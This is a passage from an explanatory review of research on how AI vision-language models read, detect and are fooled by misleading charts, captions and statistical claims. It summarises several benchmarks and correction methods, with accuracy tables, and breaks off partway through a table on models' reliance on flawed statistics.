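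The models averaged 26.4% accuracy on the misleading charts, about the same as guessing, and about 50% on the ordinary ones. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 39.9% and 71.8%, respectively. Part of this gap could come from differences in the questions, because only the CHARTOM items use the same data and questions in both sets. On those items, where only the drawing changes, average accuracy still fell from 48% to 22%, and 14 of the 19 models lost more than 20 percentage points.

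An average accuracy at the level of chance doesn't mean the models were guessing. A model that always chose the answer the misleader suggests would score zero on multiple-choice questions, so a mixture of right answers and misled ones can also average about a quarter.

People also do badly on these tests when the charts are misleading. Their accuracy falls from 80% to 39% on CALVI and from 89% to 49% on CHARTOM. The models' accuracy falls from 52% to 24% on CALVI and from 48% to 22% on CHARTOM. Both groups lose roughly half of their correct answers, but the models are much less accurate to begin with.

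The models did better on the real misleading charts, at 34.7%, partly because they could answer some questions from memory. Tonglet and colleagues found 22 questions in that set that someone could answer from general knowledge. GPT-4o got 77% of them right with the chart and 50% without it. Memorized facts help a model with well-known old charts, but not with new data such as last month's sales figures.

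All 19 models date from 2023 and 2024. In a smaller test of models from 2025, GPT-5 scored 55.9% on misleading charts and 89.5% on ordinary ones. It did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on both kinds of chart, but the gap between its two scores was no smaller, at 34 points compared with 32. The study includes no models from 2026.

### Ratings of the same data drawn two ways

A second experiment used questions that have no correct answer, as Correll and colleagues had done with people. Lauer and O'Brien had designed four pairs of charts, each pair showing the same data once fairly and once misleadingly. The question for each pair asked for a rating of the size of a difference, from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"). A model that reads the data consistently would give both charts in a pair the same rating.

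The models' ratings differed significantly for the two pairs with truncated axes, one of bar charts (*p* = 0.007) and one of line charts (*p* = 0.006). They did not differ significantly for bubble charts with distorted sizes or for a 3D pie chart. The average shift was about as large as in Lauer and O'Brien's human participants. As in the experiments by Correll and colleagues, using a line chart did not prevent the effect of truncation. Each result comes from a single pair of charts, however, and Tonglet and colleagues call the results preliminary.

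### Six attempts at correction

The team then tried six ways to help three mid-sized open models (Qwen2VL-7B, Ovis1.6-9B and InternVL2.5-8B) without retraining them. The first adds a warning that defines the flaw in the chart. The next three keep the image and add the axis labels, the data table, or both, as extracted by the model itself. The fifth discards the image and has the model answer from the table. The sixth draws a new chart from the table. The results below are averages over the three models.

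| Method | Accuracy, misleading charts | Accuracy, ordinary charts |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.6% | 54.1% |
| Image and warning | 25.7% | 54.6% |
| Image and axis labels | 24.5% | 52.2% |
| Image and table | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| Image, table and axis labels | 25.7% | 50.5% |
| Table only | 42.0% | 47.0% |
| Redrawn chart | 32.4% | 50.5% |

The vision-language model is first instructed to write out only the chart's underlying data as a table. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answers the question from that table without seeing the chart. Answering from the table raised the three models' accuracy on misleading charts by 15.4 to 19.6 points.

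Redrawing begins with the same extraction. The text-only model then writes code for the plotting library Matplotlib, and the resulting image replaces the original in the prompt. If the code fails to run, the original chart stays. By default, Matplotlib does not invert axes or space tick marks unevenly, so those flaws disappear. The gains were significant for two of the three models.

Both methods remove the misleading picture. Placing the same table beside the picture had no significant effect, apparently because the models kept relying on the picture. The clearest evidence comes from how they handled axes in a sample of 30 misleading charts. The models extracted the axes correctly from 20 to 25 of the charts, but for at least 15 they had the right axes and still answered incorrectly. The warning named the flaw correctly every time, which no real detector would do, yet it raised accuracy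 by at most 4.9 points.

### Where extraction fails

Tonglet and colleagues checked by hand whether the values were correct in the tables that InternVL2.5-8B produced for the ten most common misleaders.

| Misleader | Correct tables |
|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 6 of 7 |
| Truncated axis | 17 of 21 |
| Cherry-picking | 4 of 6 |
| Inconsistent tick intervals | 6 of 12 |
| Inappropriate axis range | 7 of 15 |
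| Inappropriate aggregation | 3 of 8 |
| Inappropriate item order | 3 of 9 |
| Inverted axis | 4 of 26 |
| 3D effects | 1 of 12 |
| Dual axis | 0 of 8 |

A model can still read the values on a chart with a truncated axis, since it only has to match the top of a bar to the axis. When the axis is inverted, the model fails to match the points to the reversed scale. When there are two vertical axes, it has to match each line to its axis. In one example, it read both lines against the left-hand axis, then switched to the right-hand axis for the final year.

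Even a correct table can lead to a wrong answer, because some misleading features, such as a confusing order of items, remain after the chart is converted to a table. The text model also sometimes answered correctly by luck, choosing "not enough information" only because the conversion had lost some of the values.

### What the corrections cost

On ordinary charts, answering from the table lowered accuracy by up to 8.5 points because extraction introduces errors. On average, as the table above shows, the method raises accuracy by 18.4 points on misleading charts and lowers it by 7 on ordinary ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 28% of charts are misleading. If 5% are, using it on every chart would lower accuracy by nearly 6 points. Redrawing the chart caused no significant loss on ordinary charts, but its average gain on misleading ones was only half as large.

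Correcting only suspicious charts would avoid most of the loss but require a detector with few false alarms. Asking models to reason step by step also reduced the loss from the table method, to near zero for Qwen2VL-7B, though the effect varied between models.

The benefit also depends on which model reads the chart and which one answers. ChartGemma, a small model trained to read charts, extracts tables well but reasons poorly. It gained 27.3 points on misleading charts when Qwen2.5-7B answered from its tables. Under the same procedure, GPT-5 mini lost 9.1 points on misleading charts and 20.1 on ordinary ones, because it reasons much better than Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment does not show whether GPT-5 mini would do better answering from its own tables.

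### Changing one feature of a chart at a time

Only a small part of Tonglet and colleagues' test uses matched pairs. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2025) uses 800 pairs, 100 for each of eight manipulations. The two charts in each pair show the same real data in the same style, so only the misleading feature differs. The manipulations are truncated axes, inverted axes, dual axes, stretched or flattened charts, 3D pies, two mismatches between chart type and data, and bubbles whose radius rather than area is proportional to the value. With these bubbles, a value twice as large gets four times the area.

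Ten models answered a neutral question about each chart on a seven-point scale and justified their choices, producing over 16,000 responses. Mahbub and colleagues counted a model as misled by a manipulation if a Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed a significant shift in its answers between the two versions. The test ranks the changes within pairs by size and checks whether those in one direction outweigh those in the other.

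Inverted axes shifted the answers of all ten models. Distorted aspect ratios affected nine models, truncated axes seven, and 3D pie charts only three. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two most robust models, mentioned the inversion in its justification for 79 of the 100 inverted charts. None of the open models ever mentioned it.

The study measured whether a model's answers shifted between the fair and misleading charts, but it did not compare those answers with the data. The test can therefore count a model as misled when it answered the fair chart wrongly and the misleading chart more accurately. A lack of shift also doesn't show that a model resisted the misleading design. For two of the weaker open models, the test statistic on truncated axes is consistent with a single changed answer in 100 pairs. These models may have resisted the truncation, or they may have given the same answer to every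 chart.

### Measuring the added error

The extended study that Mahbub, Islam and colleagues (2026) published as *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* addresses the first problem. They computed the correct option for each pair from the data table and added misleading map colours to the manipulations. Let *G* be the correct option, *O* the model's answer to the original chart and *M* its answer to the misleading one. The *Deception Score* is the average over all pairs of

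|*M* − *G*| − |*O* − *G*|.

In one example, two football clubs' revenues differ by about 15%, which makes option 3 correct. A model that chooses option 4 on the fair chart and option 6 on the truncated one is off by 1 and then by 3, so the pair contributes the difference between these errors, 2. A positive score means the misleading design added error. A model that is equally wrong on both charts scores 0, so a low score is reassuring only if the model reads fair charts well.

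The table first gives the scores with the image alone, for all charts and for charts with inverted axes. It then gives the overall scores with a correction that Mahbub and colleagues designed.

| Model | All charts | Inverted axes | All charts, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 0.25 | 2.57 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.32 | 1.99 | 0.21 |
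| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.42 | 2.19 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 1.97 | 0.26 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.53 | 2.43 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 0.56 | 2.61 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 0.62 | 2.11 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.64 | 2.09 | 0.51 |

Inverted axes account for roughly half or more of the overall score for six of the ten models. Reversing a trend moves the answer several options, from "moderate increase" to "moderate decrease", whereas exaggerating it usually moves the answer less. Larger models were not consistently less misled. Among the four Qwen3-VL models, the smallest had the lowest overall score, but it showed no difference between fair and misleading versions for truncated and dual axes, which may again reflect uniform answers.

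Some findings from the 2025 study did not hold in the 2026 study. Distorted aspect ratios shifted the answers of nine of ten models in 2025, but only those of GPT-4o in 2026. Truncated axes strongly affected Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 (*p* below 0.00000001) but had no measurable effect on it in 2026 (*p* = 0.79). The 2026 benchmark contains more variants of most manipulations, so the results may depend a good deal on the particular charts. Inverted and truncated axes shifted most models' answers in both studies. Inverted axes affected all ten models in 2025 and eight of ten in 2026, while truncated axes affected seven of ten in both.

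### Extraction that keeps the picture

The correction uses the same vision-language model twice. The model first describes the chart in a structured format that records the data, the chart type, the direction and range of each axis, and whether the drawing is 3D. It then answers the question using both the description and the original image. The scores fell for eight of the ten models and rose slightly for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smallest Qwen model.

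This seems to conflict with Tonglet and colleagues' finding that adding a table beside the image doesn't help. But unlike a table, the descriptions state which way an axis runs and where it starts, and most of the models are newer. The format also has an optional field for "visual warnings". Mahbub and colleagues emphasise that their prompts give no hint of deception, but this field encourages the model to look for something to put in it.

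The score is also an imperfect measure of improvement, because it falls if the model does better on misleading charts or worse on fair ones. With the correction, GPT-4o's score for misleading map colours fell from 0.41 to −0.07, which means the model was slightly further from the truth on the fair maps than on the misleading ones.

In a comparison of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 misleading charts, the correction failed in two ways. Sometimes the first step misread a value and the second step used the wrong value. In other cases, Flash described the inverted axis correctly but still answered from the apparent direction of the line.

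### Counting the answers a misleader invites

In *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) built the Misleading ChartQA benchmark, marking in advance the wrong answer that each misleader suggests. This let them check whether a model chose that answer, which accuracy and shifts in ratings don't show. Visualization experts wrote initial questions covering 21 misleaders and 10 chart types. GPT-4o then generated variations, which the experts and twenty doctoral students checked, leaving 3,026 questions. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on a sample of 605 questions.

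The last column of the table shows the share of wrong answers that were the trap. For a model that guessed, this would be about a third.

| Model | Correct | Trap | Other error | Traps among errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.4% | 25.4% | 49.2% | 34% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31.1% | 25.5% | 43.5% | 37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.2% | 29.5% | 36.3% | 45% |
| o1 | 34.4% | 35.6% | 30.0% | 54% |
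| GPT-4o | 34.9% | 38.4% | 26.7% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 41.0% | 29.5% | 29.5% | 50% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 48.0% | 32.0% | 20.1% | 61% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o have similar accuracy, but GPT-4o's errors cluster on the trap, the wrong answer that the misleading chart suggests. Gemini's errors are spread almost at random among the wrong answers, as they would be if it had trouble reading the charts or the questions. InternVL2.5-78B, the most accurate of the 16 models, also chose the trap in most of its wrong answers, and the share was higher for the smaller InternVL2.5-26B (64%) and InternVL2.5-8B (66%).

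The clustering is strongest for axes that run in an unconventional direction, where models chose the trap 67% of the time, the correct answer 24% and another answer 9%. Cherry-picking came second, with 52% traps and 32% correct answers. It is the only clear reasoning misleader in these comparisons. The chart isn't distorted, but the model has to realise that the data shown can't support the conclusion. Models also did badly on cherry-picking in Tonglet and colleagues' test, with 10.5% correct on six charts.

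Chen and colleagues also tried a procedure that first looks for misleaders and locates them on the chart. It raised o1's accuracy from 34% to 43% but InternVL2.5-78B's by less than one percentage point. Their benchmark has no fair versions of the charts, so it cannot show how many of the missed questions a model would also have missed on a fair chart. GPT-4o also helped write the questions it was then tested on.

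### Good readers that still misjudge charts

*LLMs have Visualization Literacy* reports that the later models Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 80%, 91% and 94% of new questions modelled on VLAT, respectively. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 beat the general public on 47 of the 53 questions. Claude's score is probably too low because the automatic scoring often marked its long explanations as wrong. Such models no longer have serious difficulty reading ordinary charts.

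The second half of *LLMs have Visualization Literacy* reuses 2,855 charts from Misleading ChartQA and adds 285 corrected ones. Models receive a list of possible misleaders with definitions and must identify which ones apply, without being told whether the chart is misleading. This tests whether they can recognize misleading features, not whether they can avoid being misled by them. Claude, which had the lowest automatic score for reading charts, identified the flaws best. It also reported the fewest flaws that weren't there, with 250 on the 285 corrected charts, compared with 418 for GPT-5.2 and 625 for Gemini 3.

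These counts are equivalent to 0.9, 1.5 and 2.2 false complaints per corrected chart. On the misleading charts, the models named 0.8, 1.5 and 1.8 wrong misleaders per chart, besides any correct ones. Removing the real flaw therefore did little to reduce false complaints. The most common false complaint was that the chart was too small, which is largely a matter of taste.

### The same mistake for different reasons

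A person and a model may overestimate the growth on a chart with a truncated axis for different reasons. The person usually reads the numbers correctly but forms an exaggerated impression from the bars. A model might do the same, or it might misread the axis and reason correctly from the wrong values.

For truncated axes, the evidence favours an effect on models similar to the one on people. InternVL2.5-8B extracted correct values from 17 of 21 truncated charts, yet the 19 models in Tonglet and colleagues' study averaged 25% on questions about such charts. Similarly, people in Correll and colleagues' third experiment typed in the right values and still rated the change as larger. These experiments show a resemblance in behaviour, but they don't show that a model has anything like a visual impression of bar length.

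Misreading explains more of the errors on 3D and dual-axis charts, where the values models extracted were nearly always wrong. Errors on charts with inverted axes are harder to classify, because a model that assumes higher on the page means a larger value will both misread the data and give the answer the designer intended, as a person making the same assumption would.

People and models score very differently on some misleaders. People averaged 91.5% on charts that show values as areas, while the models averaged 7.4%, but on dual axes people averaged 16.1% and the models 35.5%. The models' test had only five area charts and eight dual-axis charts, so the figures are rough, but differences this large are unlikely to come from sample size alone.

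Tonglet and colleagues also read the step-by-step reasoning of three models on 30 misleading charts each. They attributed 47 of the 58 wrong answers to the misleader and 11 to arithmetic. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer. The misleader category also covers both distorted judgements and values misread because of the distortion. Asking for the values and the judgement separately, on fair and misleading versions of each chart, would distinguish the two kinds of error.

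### Predicting whether a chart will mislead a person

CHARTOM, which Bharti and colleagues released in 2024, has two questions for each chart, according to *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (2026), a review of research on how machines model other minds. The FACT question asks what the data show. The MIND question, which Tonglet and colleagues did not use, asks how far the chart would mislead people, and its answer key comes from an experiment with 68 participants. According to the review, current models do poorly on both.

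A model may read a chart's values correctly without predicting that the chart will mislead readers. Another model may misread the values but still predict that readers will be misled, because it has learned that truncated axes are often considered misleading.

To mislead deliberately with accurate numbers, a model has to know what the data support and choose a presentation that will lead readers to a different conclusion. It can partly do this by copying familiar tricks such as truncated axes, since advice about them is easy to find. But to choose between several designs for a particular audience, it has to predict how that audience will interpret each one.

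A model that used its own errors to predict which charts mislead people would often be wrong. The accuracy figures for areas and dual axes suggest that it would overestimate how much area charts mislead people, who mostly read them correctly, and underestimate the effect of dual axes, which mislead people more than they mislead models. Because people and models misread different charts, a chart that one model makes to mislead another may have little effect on a person.

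## Sound charts with misleading captions

Most of the charts in these experiments mislead by how they are drawn, because researchers designed them that way or took them from collections of bad charts. To see how charts mislead in ordinary use, Lisnic, Polychronis and colleagues (2023), in *Misleading Beyond Visual Tricks*, gathered Twitter posts about COVID-19 without selecting for deception. They recorded 2.2 billion posts between May 2020 and September 2021, used two classifiers to find those likely to contain a chart, and sorted a random sample by hand, which left 9,958 posts.

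Of these, 8,419 only reported figures. The other 1,539 used a chart to argue for something, such as ending a lockdown or getting vaccinated. Lisnic and colleagues counted these posts as misleading if their arguments contained a reasoning error, and 1,291 (84%) did. Over half of the misleading posts inferred a cause from a chart that could not establish one, 45% cherry-picked, and 35% judged the data against an arbitrary threshold, for example by calling a 15% rise in deaths too small to matter.

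Only 11% of the misleading posts had a chart that broke a common design rule, compared with 13% of the other posts. In ten cases the author had misread the chart. Most of the posts that argued a point (58%) reused a screenshot from a government, a news organization or a data website. Lisnic and colleagues call such charts "vulnerable" because they are accurate but easy to use misleadingly.

Faithfully plotted charts with misleading messages are much rarer in collections of charts that people have complained about. By Lisnic and colleagues' count, they made up only 7% of the charts that Lo and colleagues labelled. Benchmarks built from such collections therefore mainly test plotting flaws, which were uncommon in the sample described above.

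The 84% depends on what counts as a reasoning error, and one person coded the full set, which covered a single polarized subject. Lisnic and colleagues had first tried a more direct measure by having four annotators rate how deceptive 400 posts were, but the annotators barely agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The count of ten misreadings covers only the people who posted the charts, who had spent some time with them. Readers scrolling past may have misread far more.

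### A trend that holds only inside the window

Suppose a town's website publishes a bar chart of burglaries from August to December. The bars start at zero, and the correct values are printed above them. Someone shares the chart with the caption "Burglaries have risen every month since the new police chief started in August."

| | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year (in the chart) | 40 | 44 | 47 | 51 | 55 |
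| Last year (not in the chart) | 52 | 57 | 61 | 66 | 72 |

The caption is true. Burglaries rose by 38% over the period, but they also rose by 38% over the same months last year, and each month's count this year is about 23% lower than last year's. Burglary in this town goes up each autumn, and the new chief's first autumn was much better than the one before, though most readers of the post would conclude that it was worse.

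A second town might have the same five bars and the same caption after years in which burglaries stayed at 38 a month. In that town, the caption would point to a real change. A detector that receives only the image and the caption has identical input in both cases, so it must give the same answer and will be wrong about one of the towns. Better chart reading can't remove this limit. The detector can still flag that five months are too few to support a claim about the chief, and identify which figures would settle the matter.

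The posts that Lisnic and colleagues discuss have similar gaps.

| Claim in the post | What the chart shows | What the reader also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccination failed in the US | More cases in summer 2021 than in summer 2020 | The sharp fall in cases in early 2021 |
| Vaccines don't work, since Iceland has 119 times Nigeria's cases | Vaccination rates and cases in both countries | Iceland did over 200 times as many tests per person |
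| Vaccination caused Uruguay's outbreak | Cases climbing after the campaign began | Other possible causes, and comparable countries |
| Vaccinated people are "super-spreaders" | More vaccinated than unvaccinated cases in one US county | The share of residents who were vaccinated |
| Hydroxychloroquine raises the risk of death | A result from a medical study | The study's later retraction |

In the fourth case, that share was probably as high as 95%, according to Visualization Design Lab's *How People Actually Lie With Charts* (2023), a summary of the research for general readers. Suppose a town has 950 vaccinated and 50 unvaccinated residents, and 75 of the vaccinated and 25 of the unvaccinated fall ill. Vaccinated people make up three quarters of the cases, but only 8% of vaccinated residents caught the disease, compared with half of the unvaccinated.

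A model may have learned some of these facts in training, because the pandemic was widely covered, and a model with a search tool could look others up. Neither training nor search helps if the missing figures are in a company's private accounts.

### Separating the chart from the caption

Lalai, Shah and colleagues tested whether models can identify which part of a post is misleading (*When Visuals Aren't the Problem*, March 2026). They assembled 3,015 chart-caption pairs in four groups.

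| | Sound caption | Misleading caption |
|---|---|---|
| Sound chart | 611 pairs from r/dataisbeautiful | 793 posts from Lisnic and colleagues' data |
| Misleading chart | 1,110 pairs from the same data and from r/dataisugly | 501 charts from the same data, with new captions |

For the last group, the researchers wrote captions that introduced specific reasoning errors. They took their categories, seven reasoning misleaders and seven design misleaders, from Lisnic and colleagues. On samples of 50, annotators agreed well on the flaws in the Reddit charts (an alpha of 0.81) and in the new captions (0.84).

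Each model received every pair twice, once with definitions of the reasoning errors and once with definitions of the design errors. It had to list every error that applied, or answer "None", and explain its choice. Like most of the earlier recognition tests, this one specified what to look for.

All eight models date from 2025. Five were commercial: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. The other three were open Qwen models from Alibaba. One of these had extra training on questions about charts, but it scored slightly below the version without that training.

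### Detection rates by type of error

The table gives recall and precision for each type of error, for the strongest model from each of the two companies.

| Error | Cases | GPT-5 recall | GPT-5 precision | Gemini 3 Pro recall | Gemini 3 Pro precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In the caption** | | | | | |
| Unsupported causal claim | 555 | 85% | 56% | 73% | 69% |
| Cherry-picking | 543 | 80% | 39% | 54% | 44% |
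| Arbitrary threshold | 471 | 50% | 64% | 40% | 73% |
| Neglected statistical nuance | 127 | 98% | 7% | 50% | 6% |
| Data validity | 68 | 18% | 10% | 28% | 25% |
| Misread chart | 26 | 62% | 2% | 29% | 2% |
| Misrepresented study | 26 | 31% | 17% | 45% | 17% |
| **In the chart** | | | | | |
| Values as area or volume | 513 | 77% | 70% | 68% | 74% |
| Dual axis | 438 | 97% | 82% | 99% | 81% |
| Unclear encoding | 409 | 83% | 23% | 68% | 29% |
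| Truncated axis | 155 | 62% | 49% | 85% | 54% |
| Unsuitable chart type | 141 | 63% | 12% | 59% | 15% |
| Inverted axis | 73 | 11% | 23% | 50% | 48% |
| Uneven bins | 18 | 78% | 6% | 67% | 7% |

Seven of the eight models had a higher F1 score for detecting unsupported causal claims in captions than for detecting truncated axes. GPT-5 scored 0.68 on causal claims and 0.54 on truncated axes, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.71 and 0.66. Lalai and colleagues suggest that explicit cause-and-effect wording makes these captions easy to recognize.

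The comparison is closer for cherry-picking. GPT-5 found more of the cherry-picked captions than of the truncated axes, but it also wrongly applied the cherry-picking label to many captions, so its F1 scores were nearly equal (0.53 and 0.54). Gemini 3 Pro scored clearly lower on cherry-picking (0.48) than on truncated axes (0.66). As a group, the five commercial models did somewhat worse on cherry-picking, mostly because of false alarms.

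Lalai and colleagues conclude more generally that models detect design errors more reliably than reasoning errors, but this ranking depends on which errors a benchmark contains. GPT-5 averaged 0.59 on design errors and 0.53 on reasoning errors, with each type of error weighted by its number of cases. However, 54% of the design errors are dual axes or values shown as areas, which are easy to see. Without those two types, GPT-5's design average would be about 0.34 and Gemini 3 Pro's about 0.42, each below that model's reasoning average.

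GPT-5 did not do well on statistical nuance either, despite its 98% recall. Almost any caption leaves out some statistical detail, and GPT-5 complained about this so often that 93% of its complaints were wrong.

### Real captions and captions written for the test

The overall figure for arbitrary thresholds combines two very different results. GPT-5 found 93% of them in captions the researchers had written, but only 16% in real posts with sound charts. For Gemini 3 Pro, the shares were 79% and 9%. The difference was much smaller for cherry-picking (85% and 75% for GPT-5) and causal claims (90% and 83%).

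Real posts often leave the threshold unstated. One caption in the benchmark reads "This in a country of 56 million", followed by a call to end the lockdown. The reader has to infer that the poster considers the number on the chart negligible for a population of that size. Researchers illustrating an arbitrary threshold probably made it more explicit, although the real and researcher-made examples also use different charts. The rates on real posts are a better guide to what a model would catch in practice.

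### How often models flag harmless pairs

The 611 harmless pairs show the cost of this sensitivity. The table gives the share for which each model reported at least one error.

| Model | Flagged caption | Flagged chart | Flagged either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17% | 45% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 38% | 58% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 58% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 85% | 91% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38% | 89% | 92% |
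| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81% | 78% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13% | 18% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, chart training | 23% | 23% | 38% |

The two small Qwen models look restrained, but they also missed most of the real errors. Qwen2.5-VL-7B found 12% of the unsupported causal claims.

GPT-5 wrongly reported cherry-picking in only 8% of the harmless pairs, but in 64% of the real posts whose captions misled in some other way. It correctly flagged those captions as misleading but gave the wrong reason. An author could easily rebut such a warning by producing the full data.

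The 8% may be too favourable, however, because the sound and misleading items come from different sources, as in Misviz. Here a model could separate them by tone, since the forum's captions are often plain descriptive titles and the misleading ones come from people arguing about a pandemic.

### Harmless posts from the same debate

*True (VIS) Lies* (April 2026) offers a harder comparison, because both kinds of post come from Lisnic and colleagues' data. Blasilli and Angelini retrieved the 1,168 misleading posts that were still available and added 1,168 others at random. They asked 16 models to interpret each chart and its caption and decide whether the chart was misleading. The prompt listed no specific errors, but it did mention that the chart might contain "distortions" or "manipulations".

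GPT-5.4 flagged 86% of the misleading posts and 67% of the others, for an accuracy of 60%. The average accuracy across all models was 54%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Google's Gemma 3 flagged all but 12 of the 1,168 harmless posts. In the full collection, 24% of posts count as misleading by this study's standard, so at GPT-5.4's rates, a flag would raise the probability that a post is misleading to only 29%.

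The labels may explain part of the failure. Blasilli and Angelini counted a post as misleading if it had a reasoning error or if its chart broke a design rule. Of the 2,373 such posts in the full collection, 1,082 had no reasoning error, and nearly all of those were neutral updates. Lisnic and colleagues did not class them as misleading, and give the example of a chart with two vertical axes that its author describes correctly. A model that called that post not misleading would be marked wrong under Blasilli and Angelini's labels.

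In the same data, only posts that argue a point could have a reasoning error, and 84% of them did. A program that flagged every such post would catch all 1,291 reasoning errors with 84% precision, without examining any charts. A detector tested on these posts should have to beat that rule. It should also have to handle arguments from both sides, since 95% of the posts opposing public health measures had a reasoning error, compared with 62% of those supporting them.

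### Naming the rhetoric and guessing the intent

Blasilli and Angelini also asked the models how each post persuaded readers and why its author might have made it that way. For the first question, the models rated five kinds of rhetoric from 0 to 6: the choice of data, signs of trustworthiness (such as a cited source), visual design, wording, and interactive features. For the second, they rated nine possible explanations, of which five are deliberate (including selective reporting and manipulation in support of a claim) and four are accidental (such as inexperience with charts or a lack of space).

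The models answered under three conditions. In the first, they had to judge whether the post was misleading. In the second, the prompt stated that it was, and in the third, the prompt also named the errors. Eleven visualization experts, who also knew the errors, each rated 12 posts for comparison.

The experts attributed design errors mainly to visual design, and reasoning errors more to the choice of data and the wording. Most models attributed both types of error to the choice of data unless the prompt named the errors. Even when it did, only GPT-5.4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick clearly distinguished the two types.

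When judging intent, the experts divided their points among nine explanations, so an even spread would give each 11%. They gave selective reporting 24% for cherry-picked posts and almost none for posts with design errors. No model reproduced the experts' whole pattern, and GPT-5.4 failed to match them on selective reporting, the explanation that fits cherry-picking best.

Telling the models that a chart was misleading also raised their ratings for intent, even though this information does not show whether the chart's author meant to mislead. This test used a second set of 130 misleading charts, from a gallery that visualization researchers maintain. The larger models mostly raised their ratings for the deliberate explanations.

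### What could confirm a guess about intent

The expert ratings in *True (VIS) Lies* can show whether a model agrees with experts, but not whether either is right about a poster's intent, because the experts saw the same posts as the model and knew no more about the posters. Nobody asked the posters what they intended, and their answers would be weak evidence, since a person who meant to mislead has a reason to deny it. Lisnic (2024) notes that a wrong or incomplete reading of a chart may be intentional or may come from a misunderstanding.

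A political rival of the police chief might have written the burglary caption, having seen last year's figures and left them out. Or a worried resident might have written it and shared the five months that the website displays by default. Because the post would be the same in either case, evidence to distinguish them would have to come from what the writer did: whether they had opened the longer series, chose the dates themselves, and repeated the claim after someone posted the missing year.

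Researchers can avoid the problem by assigning the intent. They could give two groups of writers both years of data, ask one to inform residents and the other to make the chief look bad, and then test whether a model can tell their captions apart. They could check the model's answers against the instructions, which would at least establish what each writer was trying to do.

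## Misleading statistics in prose

A model reading a statistic in prose needs to judge whether the numbers support the claim, but it may do so only when asked. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested this by giving six models the same statistical claims in two settings. In one, the model reviewed a single claim for faults. In the other, it had to produce an estimate from several conflicting sources, one of which made the claim.

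Many of the flawed claims contained impossible numbers, so they were false rather than misleading uses of accurate numbers. The experiment is still relevant because it compares what a model can say about a claim with how much the model relies on it.

### One claim in a discussion and in a review

The first task imitates a workplace chat. Colleagues share figures from a senior person, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party, then ask the model for its best estimate. The figures are for a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease. In the main comparison, the analyst disagrees with the other three.

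The experimenters varied how the analyst supported the number. Some messages gave only the number, some added a sound method, and others added both a sound method and supporting statistics. The flawed messages either described the sound method in the same words but gave impossible statistics, or used a method unsuited to the question.

| Subject | Valid statistic | Impossible statistic | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
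| Retention of 75% | 95% interval of 72–78% | 95% interval of 74.97–75.03% | About ±1.7 points for 2,400 accounts |
| Advertising return | *p* = 0.006 | *p* = 0.00003 | *p* of at least 0.00029 |
| Disease prevalence | Correlation of 0.71 | Correlation of 0.97 | Correlation of about 0.75 |

The retention flaw is visible from the numbers alone. With 2,400 accounts, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or 0.0088, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%. An interval as narrow as the analyst's would require about eight million accounts.

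Spotting the advertising flaw requires knowing about permutation tests, which compare the real result with the results from every possible way of assigning the ads. Fourteen sales areas can be assigned to two groups of seven in 3,432 ways, and the real assignment is one of them, so *p* cannot be lower than 1/3,432. Spotting the prevalence flaw requires knowing that wastewater samples and clinical data are both noisy, which limits how closely they can agree.

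To measure reliance on the analyst, let *a* be the analyst's figure, *c* the average of the other sources and *e* the model's estimate. The weight on the analyst is

(*e* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*).

A weight of 0 means that the model's estimate matched the average of the other sources, and a weight of 1 means that it matched the analyst's figure. If the analyst reports 75% and the others average 46%, an estimate of 60.5% gives a weight of 0.5.

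### Why criticism did not count as detection

The prompt for the second task told the model it was a statistical reviewer and asked it to check the analyst's claim "for any statistical issues". All six models criticised every valid claim, so a yes-or-no score would have been uninformative. False alarms were also common on valid charts.

Pradhan and Goley therefore used a three-way score. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, received a description of the real flaw and sorted each review by whether it named that flaw, raised only other concerns or raised none. Only naming the specific flaw counted as detection. One of the two researchers labelled 100 reviews without seeing the model's labels and agreed with 95 of them. In the other five, the researcher counted a detection that the model had not.

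This score measures how often a model names the right flaw, but not how often it reports the same flaw in a sound claim. A model that called every interval too narrow would score 100% on the retention claims. Some criticism of the valid claims may also have been fair, since the valid interval of 72–78% is about 1.7 times as wide as the interval the simple formula gives.

### What the models knew and what they used

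The table shows how often each model named the impossible statistic in a review, followed by the average weight it gave the analyst in the discussion when the other three sources disagreed.

| Model | Named: retention | Named: advertising | Named: prevalence | Weight, valid | Weight, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 15% | 96% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 7% | 97% | 0.72 | 0.64 |
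| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 84% | 0.40 | 0.39 |
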